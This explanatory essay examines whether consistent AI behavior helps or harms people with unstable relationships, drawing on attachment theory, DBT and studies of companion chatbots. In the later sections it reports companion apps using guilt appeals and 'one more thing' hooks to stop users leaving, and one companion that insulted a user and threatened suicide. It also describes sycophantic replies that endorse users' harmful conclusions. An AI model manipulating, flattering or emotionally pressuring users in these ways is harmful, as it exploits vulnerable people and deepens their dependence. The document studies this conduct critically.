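# Does consistent AI behavior help or harm people with unstable relationships?

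## What consistent behavior and unstable relationships mean

Conversational AI systems are available at any hour, respond in an even tone and seldom criticize users. They include general assistants such as ChatGPT and companion apps built for ongoing emotional relationships, such as Replika. Some users of both have relationships with other people that keep breaking down, and researchers disagree about how the AI's consistency affects them. It may give them practice and a sense of security that they can carry into friendships and marriages, but it may also let them avoid the effort of having those relationships.

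The question has no single answer, mainly because "consistent" covers several properties, and an AI can have one without the others. It may always be reachable but have a different personality after an update. Or its personality may never change, yet it may tell a woman that she was right in a quarrel and then, given the same facts, tell her husband that he was.

Most adults don't use AI for emotional support, but the practice is much more common among young people and people in distress. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. The share was 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). *Neural steering vectors reveal dose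 and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) asked a broader question and found that 33% of 2,028 UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which almost half of the generative-AI users with severe psychological distress turned to these tools for help. Severe distress is not the same as having unstable relationships, but it is the closest measure among these figures.

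### Unstable relationships and their neighbors

Unstable relationships are close relationships with repeated rupture, fear of abandonment, or swings between closeness and hostility. A person can have them with or without a psychiatric diagnosis.

Insecure attachment is related to relationship instability, but it describes a person's expectations rather than the state of any one relationship. Attachment theory holds that people have an inborn system that drives them to seek protective others when they feel threatened, and that their history with those others shapes what they expect from the next one. *Extending the Transdiagnostic Model of Attachment and Psychopathology* (Ein-Dor, Viglin and Doron, 2016) describes adult insecurity along two continuous dimensions. Attachment anxiety is how much someone worries that others will not be there in times of need. People high in anxiety call for help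 insistently, sometimes intrusively. Attachment avoidance is how much someone distrusts a partner's goodwill and tries to cope alone. Secure people score low on both. Anxiety fits the picture of an unstable relationship well, but avoidance fits it less well because a person who keeps everyone at a distance may have few quarrels and no dramatic ruptures, but also little closeness.

Unstable relationships are one of the diagnostic criteria for borderline personality disorder (BPD). *What we have learned about early detection and intervention* (Kaess and Cavelti, 2025) estimates that BPD affects roughly 1–3% of adults and lists the nine criteria from DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual. The relationship criterion describes a pattern of intense, unstable relationships in which the person alternates between idealizing and devaluing the other. Another criterion is frantic effort to avoid real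 or imagined abandonment. The rest concern identity, impulsivity, self-harm, mood, emptiness, anger, and paranoia or dissociation under stress. A diagnosis requires any five of the nine, so a person can have BPD without meeting the relationship criterion. Of the 256 combinations that qualify, 93 leave it out, but the combinations are not equally common, so this count doesn't show how many patients lack it. A person can also have unstable relationships for years and never meet five criteria.

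Reinhard, Nenov-Matt and Padberg (2022), in *Loneliness in Personality Disorders*, define loneliness as an aversive feeling that arises when a person perceives their relationships as unsatisfactory. In the studies they review, people with BPD feel lonelier than healthy controls, and the lonelier ones have smaller social networks, but network size and social functioning do not explain all of the loneliness. *Serial mediation pathways linking attachment security to loneliness* ties anxious attachment more to emotional loneliness, the lack of someone close, and avoidant attachment to social loneliness, the lack of a wider circle. Many people are also lonely without having unstable relationships. One of the 20 AI companion users interviewed for *Interpersonalized Affordances* (Eom and Renner, 2026) was recently divorced and dealt with over a hundred people a day at work, but still missed deeper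 conversation.

Social anxiety is a fear of being judged or rejected in social situations. Like BPD, it involves sensitivity to rejection, and insecure attachment is common in both. But a socially anxious person may avoid parties, phone calls and dates, and so have too few relationships for any to be turbulent. In one comparison that Reinhard and colleagues cite, 32 patients with BPD also tended to perceive others as more negative and less trustworthy than patients with social anxiety disorder did.

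Autism consists of persistent difficulties in social communication together with restricted, repetitive behavior or interests. It starts in early childhood, whereas personality disorders typically develop between adolescence and early adulthood (Allely, Woodhouse and Mukherjee, 2023, *Autism spectrum disorder and personality disorders*). Unstable relationships, fear of abandonment, and swings between adoration and contempt are not part of its definition. Clinicians still confuse autism with BPD because people with either diagnosis can struggle to maintain relationships, and *The experiences of autistic adults* attributes some of the misdiagnosis to clinician bias. Some people have both conditions. One of them said in *‘The true me’*, "BPD makes me crave connections, but autism makes socialising exhausting." People who crave connection and people who find socializing exhausting could both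 like a predictable AI, but for different reasons, so a finding about one group doesn't automatically apply to the other.

### One quarrel, four AIs

Suppose Mara cooks dinner for her partner, and he comes home two hours late without calling. She tells him he has never loved her. He goes to his brother's for the night and says he will call in the morning. Over the evening, Mara writes to an AI five times. At eight she is hurt and describes what happened. At nine she is furious and calls him a liar who has always used her. At ten she asks whether to end the relationship by text that night. At eleven she asks whether he still loves her, and at twenty past eleven she asks again, though nothing new has happened in between.

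An AI that always reassures tells her at 8:00 that she did nothing wrong and that everything will be fine. It says much the same at 9:00, and at 10:00 it adds that whatever she decides will be right. At 11:00 and 11:20 it gives her much the same reassurance as it did at 8:00.

An AI that mirrors her mood replies sadly at eight. At nine it replies indignantly and agrees that he is a liar. At ten, while her messages are still angry, it tells her that she deserves better and should leave. By eleven she is frightened, and it dwells on how awful it would be if he never came back.

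An erratic AI is affectionate with Mara at eight, lectures her about her temper at nine, and does not answer at ten. At eleven it gushes, and twenty minutes later it curtly tells her that it has been through this already. On another evening the order would be different, for no reason she could find.

The last AI applies a consistent rule: acknowledge the feeling, assert only what the facts support, discourage irreversible decisions made in the heat of the moment unless she is in danger, and answer a question about the future honestly but only once. At eight it mostly comforts her. At nine it acknowledges her anger but doesn't agree that one late evening shows he has always lied. At ten it asks whether she feels safe with him and whether she was thinking of leaving before tonight. If she feels safe and wasn't already thinking of leaving, it suggests deciding tomorrow. At eleven it tells her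 that it cannot know what he feels and reminds her that he said he would ring. At twenty past eleven it points out that she asked this a short while ago and that nothing has changed, and it asks what would help her get through to the morning, perhaps calling a friend. Her last two questions are worded identically, but the replies differ because the AI takes into account that she has already asked.

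One property that separates these AIs is dependable availability, which means that the AI answers whenever the user approaches it and does not withdraw. Of the four, only the erratic AI lacks it. Interviewees in Eom and Renner's study valued this availability a lot. One described going over the same worry with an AI at two in the morning, when it felt too repetitive to take to a friend again.

Stable character means that the AI's values, tone and manner stay recognizable within a conversation, between conversations and across versions. This is separate from availability. The mirroring AI is available to Mara all evening, but its character isn't stable, because it is mournful at eight and accusatory at nine.

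An AI has stable standards if it judges the same facts the same way, whoever tells them and however upset that person is, even if its manner changes. One way to check is to imagine Mara's partner telling the AI the same story. The reassuring AI would tell him, too, that he did nothing wrong, so its standards are unstable even though its character is stable.

A uniform response is much the same answer, usually reassurance, whatever the user does. In practice, uniform responses and stable standards rarely go together, though people easily confuse them, because applying the same standards to different behavior leads to different responses. A contingent response changes with what the user does, according to a steady rule. It can look erratic from outside because erratic responses also vary, but the user could learn what the variation depends on only if the response is contingent.

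By that definition, the mirroring AI is also contingent, because it follows a rule of matching her mood. But it lacks stable standards, since its verdict on her partner changed between eight and ten although the facts did not. Contingency can also be harmful. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used guilt appeals or similar tactics when users tried to leave. These tactics are contingent because they respond to what the user does according to a steady rule.

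Nonjudgment is the absence of criticism, rejection or social penalty. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A listener can disagree with Mara without judging her, by telling her she is wrong about something and thinking no less of her. Avoiding both judgment and sycophancy is harder when the facts count against the user. If Mara asked whether it was fair to tell her partner that he never loved her, an accurate answer would contain some criticism, so an AI that gave one could avoid only rejection and social penalty.

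De Freitas also treats these as distinct features when he compares AI companions with other things people become attached to. Of the features he lists, objects have only availability. Pets are available, responsive and nonjudgmental, but not validating. Humans are validating and responsive, but not always available or reliably nonjudgmental. AI companions have all of these features. However, De Freitas's definition of "validating" is too broad for the quarrel, because it covers affirming either a person's feelings or their perspective. Mara's hurt should be acknowledged at nine o'clock, but her theory that he has always used her is a claim about another person, and affirming it on this evidence would be sycophancy.

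| Property | Always reassures | Mirrors mood | Erratic | Steady rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable availability | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stable character | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Stable standards | No | No | No | Yes |
| Uniform response | Yes | No | No | No |
| Contingent response | No | Yes, on mood alone | No | Yes |
| Nonjudgment toward the user | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, unless the facts call for criticism |
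| Sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Now and then | No |

Someone who praises an AI for being "consistent" could have either the left-hand or the right-hand column in mind.

### Skill-building and substitution

There are two competing hypotheses about what happens to Mara after a few months of such evenings. On the skill-building hypothesis, she practices things with the AI that she can later do with people, such as waiting before she answers or complaining without accusing, and she becomes a little more secure. *Digital Companionship* (2025) proposes a version of this based on users' own accounts, describing AI relationships as transitional bridges that build transferable skills and confidence. One Replika user in the paper associated human partners with excitement and unpredictability and AI partners with stability.

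The substitution hypothesis holds that people give the AI time and effort they would otherwise have given to other people. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, call this social displacement, and reason that human relationships involve reciprocity and shared experience that a chatbot may not supply. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) describes a possible loop in which lonely people turn to chatbots for relief, see others less, and end up lonelier. Substitution may also happen more subtly. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers' use of companion chatbots, warns that getting immediate affirmation can become easier than tolerating disagreement. For Mara, that would mean she stops arguing with her partner because she no longer raises things with him.

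The skill-building and substitution hypotheses predict different results for three outcomes: transfer, time with people, and well-being. Transfer means that a skill practiced with an AI carries over to relationships with people. If skill-building is right, Mara's partner and friends should notice a change in how she quarrels, even if they don't know she uses an AI. Her time with people should hold steady or grow, and her well-being should improve over months and stay improved if she loses the AI. If substitution is right, her partner and friends should notice no change or find her less patient. She should spend less time with people, and her well-being should stagnate or fall, with any fall accompanying the loss of human contact.

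Both hypotheses predict that she will feel better at midnight, so even strong evidence that talking to an AI soothes people doesn't distinguish between them. Continued use is weak evidence too, because many users in *Digital Companionship* expected to keep their AI relationships in some form even as they returned to fuller social lives. Both hypotheses can also be true of the same person, who might learn to word a complaint well but see her sister half as often. The answer may also differ between columns of the table, since it is hard to see what skill the reassuring AI would teach.

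### How to read the studies

In a randomized trial, researchers assign people to conditions by chance so that the groups start out alike on average in loneliness, temperament and everything else. A later difference between the groups therefore probably comes from the conditions. Kirk and colleagues had UK adults talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person either a cold, formal version or one that was to some degree relationship-seeking, meaning it invited a bond through things like simulated emotion and self-disclosure. A separate group of 1,506 people talked to an AI once.

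Comparing a warm chatbot with a cold one shows what warmth does, but not whether either is better than no chatbot. Testing that requires a group without AI, such as the one in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which ran for three weeks. It also matters who took part. The UK participants resembled the census population, so their results mostly describe people in ordinary circumstances. Their conversations were also short and scheduled, unlike Mara's evening.

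A waitlist control is a common and rather lenient comparison group. Its members carry on as usual and get the treatment later. This accounts for the improvement many people would have made anyway, since they tend to sign up when they feel worst. But people on the list know they are waiting, while those in treatment get attention and expect to benefit. If chatbot users improve more than people on a waitlist, the chatbot was better than waiting for one, but a notebook or a weekly phone call might have helped as much.

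In a correlational survey, researchers measure AI use and, for instance, well-being, and check whether they go together, without assigning anyone to use AI more or less. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of the companion platform Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Following the same people over time is considerably better than surveying them once, because researchers can account for how people were doing at the start. But the follow-up survey measured chatbot use and time with other people at the same moment, so it cannot show which changed first. Heavy use may have reduced the time people spent with others, or people may have turned to the chatbot after losing that time. The second possibility is a serious one for people with unstable relationships, since a single rupture can empty someone's evenings and lead them to a chatbot in the same week.

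## Dependable response and insecure attachment

Attachment theory supplies the strongest argument that a consistent AI could do lasting good. The argument has five premises:

1. Inconsistent care makes people anxious about whether others will be there for them.
2. An AI can respond dependably.
3. People form attachments to AI systems.
4. Attachment to a dependable AI gives a person felt security, meaning confidence that comfort is within reach.
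5. The person carries that security into relationships with other people.

If all five are true, a year of talking to a dependable AI should leave Mara less frightened the next time her partner comes home late. There is good evidence that people become attached to AI systems, but very little evidence that this attachment makes them more secure with other people, and hardly any of that evidence comes from people whose relationships are unstable.

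### Sensitive care and consistent care

John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who founded attachment theory, attributed differences between children mainly to how their caregivers behaved. Mary Ainsworth, a developmental psychologist, looked for this link by observing infants and caregivers at home and then in a laboratory procedure called the Strange Situation. Researchers watch how an infant explores an unfamiliar room full of toys and responds to the caregiver around two brief separations, as described in *Disorganized attachment in infancy*.

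Secure infants protest when the caregiver leaves, but they seek comfort on the caregiver's return and are playing again within about three minutes. Ambivalent infants, also called resistant, are upset even before the separation and hard to console after it. According to *Filming disorganized attachment*, they distrust a caregiver who offers them a toy, as if it were meant to fob them off. Ainsworth's home observations suggested that unreliable, inconsistent care was the reason, according to *Environmental and genetic influences on early attachment*. An infant who can't predict whether crying will work has good reason to start early and keep going. Adults can do something similar, which researchers call hyperactivation. De Freitas describes it as anxiety about the relationship combined with greater efforts to get reassurance and closeness. An example would be asking an AI twice in twenty minutes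 whether your partner still loves you.

Consistency alone doesn't make a child secure. Ainsworth described avoidant infants, whose caregivers tended to reject their distress, and some of those caregivers were entirely consistent about it.

Ainsworth thought that sensitivity made children secure. Nivison, Fearon and colleagues (2026), in *Annual Research Review*, define it as noticing a child's signal, interpreting it correctly, and responding quickly and appropriately. The right response therefore depends on the signal. A caregiver who met every cry with a bottle would be uniform but not very sensitive, because babies also cry when they have a wet nappy. Applied to AI, the theory gives much more support to a system that works out what Mara needs each time she writes than to one that sends her the same reassurance at eight and at eleven.

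The link between sensitivity and security is also weaker than popular accounts of attachment suggest. Nivison and colleagues pooled meta-analyses covering 37,444 participants and found a correlation of 0.25, so something other than sensitivity must account for most of the variation in security. If researchers split children into halves on both measures, a correlation of that size would put about 58% of the children with more sensitive caregivers in the more secure half, compared with 42% of the rest. An older meta-analysis found nearly the same correlation, 0.24, and *A short-term longitudinal study of correlates and sequelae of attachment security* notes that the association was significantly weaker in clinical samples.

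All of this evidence comes from children and the people raising them. Even if inconsistent care in childhood made an adult anxious, it doesn't follow that consistent care now would undo that anxiety, and certainly not that consistent care from software would.

### Attachment to an AI

An AI can easily be dependably available. Someone who fears overwhelming other people can write to it ten times in an evening, and *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) points out that users needn't worry about annoying it.

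Sensitivity is harder for an AI to provide. De Freitas cites audits in which companion apps often responded inappropriately to depression, anxiety and thoughts of self-harm, when people most need an attachment figure. An AI can also respond quickly and warmly but misread what a person needs. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had started romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. One told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard, and it answered that retreating was a smart way to protect herself. This encouraged the habit she was worried about, yet she came to trust the companion more and asked for its judgment more often.

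De Freitas argues that users of AI companions form attachments in the full sense of the word, because they show all four of the markers researchers use to recognize one.

Proximity maintenance is the wish to stay close. In one study, 14 Replika users talked to the app daily, and some kept it open while they worked. In another, Replika users rated their companion as closer than anyone in their lives except a family member. ChatGPT users rated ChatGPT as less close than every human relationship, so the bond seems to depend heavily on the product and on who chooses it. Separation distress is sadness or longing when the attachment figure is gone. Some users have grieved after updates changed their companion.

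A safe haven is someone to turn to for comfort. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 12% used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. A secure base is someone whose support gives a person the confidence to go off and do other things. As evidence of this role, De Freitas cites a six-week study in which college students with a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university than students without one. He also cites the 18% of surveyed teenagers who used companions to practice social interactions.

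De Freitas concedes that the secure-base evidence is the most tentative of the four, because studies rarely compare these spillovers with the effects of other kinds of support. This limitation is important here because the secure base is the only marker that involves doing better away from the AI. Feeling connected to a university is different from trusting a partner, and the teenagers' answers show that they practiced, but not whether it helped. De Freitas also cites a four-week trial and a year-long panel that raise the opposite worry, that companions weaken social skills or replace socializing, but he points out that neither had a comparison group without AI.

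De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment" objects. He expects them to draw out especially strong attachment behavior because they have more of the features he thinks strengthen a bond than any other attachment target he considers. People with unstable relationships may be the most susceptible, because he cites research finding that people are more likely to become attached to objects when those close to them don't consistently provide safety. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?* describes the AI's reliability as restorative for users who have experienced emotional neglect.

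Strong attachment behavior doesn't mean that a person is securely attached, though. In the Strange Situation, ambivalent infants cling and protest the most. Two of De Freitas's four markers, proximity maintenance and separation distress, can therefore increase as a person becomes less secure. If AI companions produce unusual amounts of both, that is consistent with their being very good attachment figures, but also with a lot of anxious attachment. *Human-AI attachment* reports that some researchers want to apply the classic definition to bonds with AI, which requires an attachment figure to be both a safe haven and a secure base. The case for calling these bonds attachments is still incomplete by that standard.

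Another difficulty with the last premise is that security with an AI may not carry over to people. Suppose Mara learns over a year that the AI always answers. She could reasonably conclude that AIs are dependable and that men who leave for their brother's house are not. The security would carry over only if she also came to expect more of people, or if being calmer changed how she treated them and so how they treated her. The second route seems somewhat plausible, because a person who has calmed down by ten o'clock may not send the text that ends the relationship.

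### Four weeks with a warmer or colder AI

The trial by Kirk and colleagues tests the last three premises better than interviews with companion users do, because the 2,028 UK adults who signed up did not choose their AI and the researchers measured attachment and well-being in the same people.

The researchers controlled the AI's warmth with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. A steering vector is a list of the same length, and adding it to a layer's activations makes a particular behavior more likely. The researchers multiplied the vector by a number, *λ*, before adding it. A *λ* of +1 made the AI joke, describe feelings and act personally invested in the user, while a *λ* of −1 subtracted the vector and made the AI cold and formal. A *λ* of 0 left the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B,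 unchanged. The trial used *λ* values of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1, with about 400 people at each setting.

Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a model to abandon them. In simulated tests where a user asked the AI to change its manner, instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

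In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding versions. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because participants found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than before and the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

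By contrast, separation distress was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking AI. Each week, people rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Their distress rose over the month in every condition, but faster with the warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, so some of it may be ordinary sadness at an ending. But people also felt less understood by the AI over the same month, which is not what one would hope to see in a deepening relationship.

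Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship were all highest at a warmth setting of +0.5, and maximum warmth put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and put the median 2025 model at about +0.28, so the setting that produced the most attachment was not very unusual.

At the end, the researchers told participants that the AI's servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye and leaving at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for the same pay, and 44% did it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as among 1,506 other people who had spoken to the AI only once. The researchers did not randomly assign people to these two groups, so this comparison is weaker than the others, but a month of conversations does seem to have left some people attached enough to want to say goodbye.

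Kirk and colleagues then grouped participants by whether their liking for the AI and their separation distress had risen or fallen over the month. Both rose in 45% of people and fell in 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more but felt less separation distress. The remaining 23% liked it less but felt more separation distress, a pattern that researchers associate with the early stages of dependence. The groups were based only on the direction of change, so this last group could include people whose ratings had barely moved.

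Relationship-seeking AI made that profile more common. Roughly 4 more people in every 100 showed it than with relationship-avoiding AI. This is a number needed to harm of 23, meaning that one additional person would be affected for every 23 who received the relationship-seeking version. Some participants had been assigned to discuss emotional topics and others UK policy. The difference was about 9 people in 100, a number needed to harm of 11, when relationship-seeking AI on emotional topics was compared with relationship-avoiding AI on policy. "Harm" here means showing the profile, and the trial did not show that these people were worse off.

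In the trial, relationship-seeking AI slightly improved people's mood straight after a conversation. After four weeks, it had made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or to social health, which combined loneliness and social connectedness (0.04, 95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow, so the trial probably didn't miss a sizeable average benefit. People who discussed their emotional lives finished the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy.

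The results support the premise that people form attachments to AI. They give little support to the premise that attachment brings security and none to the premise that security spreads to other relationships, at least as measured by the social-health scores. If warmth had created a secure base, those scores should have started to change.

However, the trial varied the AI's warmth, not its consistency. Steering kept the AI's manner steady all month in every condition, so there was no erratic AI for comparison. Conversations were scheduled, so participants could not rely on the AI being available whenever they needed it. The closest test of consistency compared an AI that remembered earlier conversations with one that started afresh each time, with half the participants assigned to each. People clearly noticed the difference, but it had no effect on their emotional or social health.

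People who don't fear abandonment have little to gain from a new secure base, so an average effect of zero among ordinary adults is weak evidence about people who do fear it. Those people might benefit more than average, but they might also become dependent more easily, which the survey evidence tends to support.

### Anxious attachment and problematic use

*People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* (Petrova, 2025) describes a survey of 504 Chinese adults by Shupeng Heng and Ziwan Zhang. People with more attachment anxiety reported more problematic use, meaning compulsive use that disrupts daily life, such as trying to cut back and failing. They also reported stronger emotional bonds with the AI, which partly accounted for the link between anxiety and problematic use. But attachment anxiety did not significantly predict problematic use among people who had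 little tendency to see AI as human-like. This suggests that anxious people are at risk mainly when they see the AI as human-like, which would make a companion that discloses things about itself a worse choice for them than a plain assistant.

Li and Liu analyzed 534 questionnaires and found that anxious attachment was linked to problematic chatbot use through social anxiety and empathy for the chatbot, while avoidant attachment was linked to it mostly through social anxiety. Avoidant people may therefore overuse an AI without feeling much for it, because it lets them avoid other people.

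A small interview study illustrates how that could work. In *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, Lin and Hou (2026) interviewed seven students who were in romantic relationships and regularly used ChatGPT. The secure students used it to sort out their thoughts and said it didn't replace talking to a partner. Some avoidant students used it when their emotions were strongest, which was also when they were least willing to approach their partner. One conceded that it might be a crutch for avoiding vulnerability. The study is little more than an illustration, since it had only seven participants, who picked their own attachment style after a short briefing. None of them chose the anxious style, which is closest to fear of abandonment.

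*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026) is the survey most directly relevant to felt security. It covered 666 adults in China who had used AI companions or similar products in the past month. The more the AI met people's needs for autonomy, competence and connection, the more dependent on it they tended to be, and in an exploratory analysis this link was stronger among people high in attachment anxiety. If a dependable AI worked as a secure base, meeting an anxious person's needs should make them less preoccupied with it over time. The results suggest the opposite, but not decisively. The dependence scale included an item about feeling understood by the AI, which is close to having one's need for connection met, so overlap between the two questionnaires may explain part of the correlation.

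None of these surveys followed people over time. Attachment insecurity may precede AI use, but *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* notes that it may also emerge alongside that use or reflect an unmeasured background condition.

Another problem is that Liu and colleagues recruited participants from online communities of AI companion users. Someone who relied on a companion for six months, became more confident and stopped using it would no longer be in such a community, and wouldn't have qualified for the survey anyway. Surveys of current users will tend to miss these people, even though they are the ones we would expect to find if the attachment argument is correct.

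It is also unclear whether availability itself contributes to problematic AI use. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on such use, found inconsistent evidence of a link with constant availability. Problematic use was more consistently associated with how users perceived the AI, for instance as emotionally intelligent, warm or sentient. Individual users do sometimes blame availability, usually together with something else. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), one user described enjoying both the round-the-clock presence and the endless compliments, which a developer could remove without making the AI less available.

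Anxious people may not feel secure even with an AI that always answers, because they can still worry about what the answer will be. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* describes research on attachment anxiety toward AI, which shows up as a need for reassurance and a fear that the response will be inadequate.

### When unpredictability binds people

An erratic AI could be harder to leave than a consistent one. In conditioning experiments, an animal rewarded for only some of its lever presses, which psychologists call intermittent reinforcement, will usually keep pressing for longer after the rewards stop than an animal rewarded every time. When rewards have been irregular, a period without them seems normal. Many people will recognize the pattern from a partner who is occasionally wonderful, and the ambivalent infant may be responding to something similar, because protest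 sometimes works.

This gives developers a reason to avoid erratic behavior, but it also means a user's devotion is poor evidence that an AI has been good to them.

The best-documented hard case is companion apps that discourage users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six apps by having a language model chat with each and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Flourish, a wellness app, never responded manipulatively. Across the other five, 37.4% of replies used a manipulative tactic, from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, some pleaded that the AI existed only for the user, and others hinted at something interesting the user would have to stay to hear. The replies came after only four exchanges, so they weren't a response to a long relationship.

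The audit doesn't quite show intermittent reward. The researchers started fresh conversations or used new accounts, often with different characters, so they didn't record what one person experiences over many evenings with the same companion. But if one user's experience resembles the totals, goodbyes on most of these apps will sometimes go smoothly and sometimes not.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or a manipulative one. They could then leave or keep chatting. In another, 1,137 adults read a short farewell exchange on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

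| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "One more thing" (curiosity) | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" (guilt appeal) | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people chatting longer. The curiosity hook, the closest to an uncertain reward, was the most effective and did not raise the intention to quit. The guilt appeal kept people only briefly and made them much more inclined to leave the app for good. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra messages, though anger partly did, and many people who kept writing were politely repeating that they had to go.

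On this evidence, guilt appeals look like a bad way to keep users from leaving, but these participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and guilt usually depends on closeness. De Freitas has since proposed a mechanism that would operate in longer relationships. Besides an attachment system, people have a caregiving system that motivates them to comfort someone who seems distressed. When a companion pleads with a user not to go, leaving means both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who appears to need help. De Freitas suggests that companions could replace human contact in a less obvious way if people give the AI the care they would have given to others. He predicts that guilt appeals will work better on more attached users, but the earlier experiments don't settle this. De Freitas and colleagues found no difference between 5-minute and 15-minute conversations,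 but they tested only the curiosity hook in that comparison, and it doesn't appeal to the user's caregiving.

Chen and Hiniker interviewed people about longer relationships. One woman's companion asked her every morning whether she really loved him, and did not believe her when she swore that she did. She came to think that he might need companionship more than she did, and after more than a year she was still with him. The software behaves like an anxiously attached partner and the human has to be the dependable one, so any practice she gets is in reassuring a partner who stays unconvinced.

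Another woman's AI companion was courteous at first, but later it called her an idiot and objected to the dress she wanted to wear to a party. When she tried to end the relationship, it threatened suicide. She left, and was afraid to try again. A user, rather than the company, had created the character, basing it on a fictional one with a mental illness, but the company had supplied the product that ran it. The researchers found some of their 16 participants by approaching people who had posted publicly about their AI relationships, and people with dramatic stories may be more likely to post.

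One participant in the farewell experiments wrote online afterwards that the chatbot was like an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide over a breakup. The experiments drew on the general public and did not single out people who had been in relationships like that. Such people might recognize the chatbot's plea sooner than others and log off, or they might stay to calm it down, as they had learned to do with their ex.

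## Validation and limits in treating borderline personality disorder

Therapists who treat BPD have to be dependable for patients who expect people to leave them. They have also had decades to learn which kinds of dependability make these patients worse. Their methods are therefore a good guide to how an AI should be consistent, even though many people with unstable relationships don't have BPD.

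### Steady rules in dialectical behavior therapy

The most commonly studied psychotherapy for BPD is dialectical behavior therapy (DBT), which the psychologist Marsha Linehan developed. *The potential use of artificial intelligence in the therapy of borderline personality* (Szalai, 2020) summarizes Linehan's theory that BPD develops when an emotionally sensitive child grows up among people who dismiss what the child feels. A therapist who only pushes such a patient to change sounds like the people who dismissed her, but sympathy alone leaves her no better able to cope.

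DBT therapists therefore combine validation with demands for change. *Possible Role and Function of AI Conversational Agents in Dialectical Behavior Therapy* (Liljedahl, Ali and colleagues, 2026) explains that a therapist validates a patient's response by telling her that it makes sense, given her history and current circumstances, without endorsing whatever is harmful in it. If Mara were in DBT, her therapist might tell her that a two-hour wait would hurt most people and then ask what she could have said instead of telling her partner that he had never loved her.

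The therapy assumes that many of a patient's difficulties come from missing skills, so patients attend a group that teaches them to tolerate distress, regulate their emotions and deal with other people. One exercise is a script for making a request. The patient describes what happened, explains how she felt about it, asks for what she wants and points out how the other person would benefit. Mara could use it to ask her partner to call when he is running late.

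People in a crisis tend to forget the skills they learned in a group, so patients can also phone their therapist between sessions for help using them. Liljedahl and colleagues give the example of a patient who calls after a bad exam grade with a strong urge to harm herself. The therapist first acknowledges how hard she worked and how anxious she is about failing the course, and then helps her plan the rest of the evening.

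Therapists can't answer coaching calls at all hours. Under Linehan's 24-hour rule, a patient who has harmed herself has to wait a day before phoning for coaching, unless her life is in danger. This way she gets extra contact by calling before she harms herself, not afterwards.

The 24-hour rule applies reinforcement, which means responding to a behavior in a way that makes it more likely to happen again. DBT therapists try to reinforce skillful behavior, but they can't recognize it just by what the patient does. Calling during an intense urge is skillful for a patient who can't yet get through it alone, but it is a safety behavior if she no longer wants coaching and hopes to be reassured again that nothing bad will happen.

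A good DBT therapist follows the same rule each time, even when it leads to different responses. She might talk a patient through the whole evening in March, but when the patient rings with the same worry in October, ask which skills the patient has tried. The patient may find this colder than reassurance, but she can learn what to expect. Of the four AIs Mara wrote to, the one with a steady rule comes closest to this approach. The one that always reassures her provides at most the validation half of DBT, and does it badly, because it endorses her conclusions as well as her feelings.

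Dialectical behavior therapy (DBT) works moderately well for borderline personality disorder (BPD). *A digital therapeutic for people with borderline personality disorder in Germany (EPADIP-BPD)* (Assmann, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) cites meta-analyses in which DBT reduced BPD symptoms by 0.36 to 0.60 standard deviations more than usual care. *DBT outclasses SSRI/M in reducing suicide among borderline personality disorder patients* (MIMS, 2025) describes a trial of 84 people in which six months of DBT reduced suicide-related events and self-injury more than antidepressants with clinical management did.

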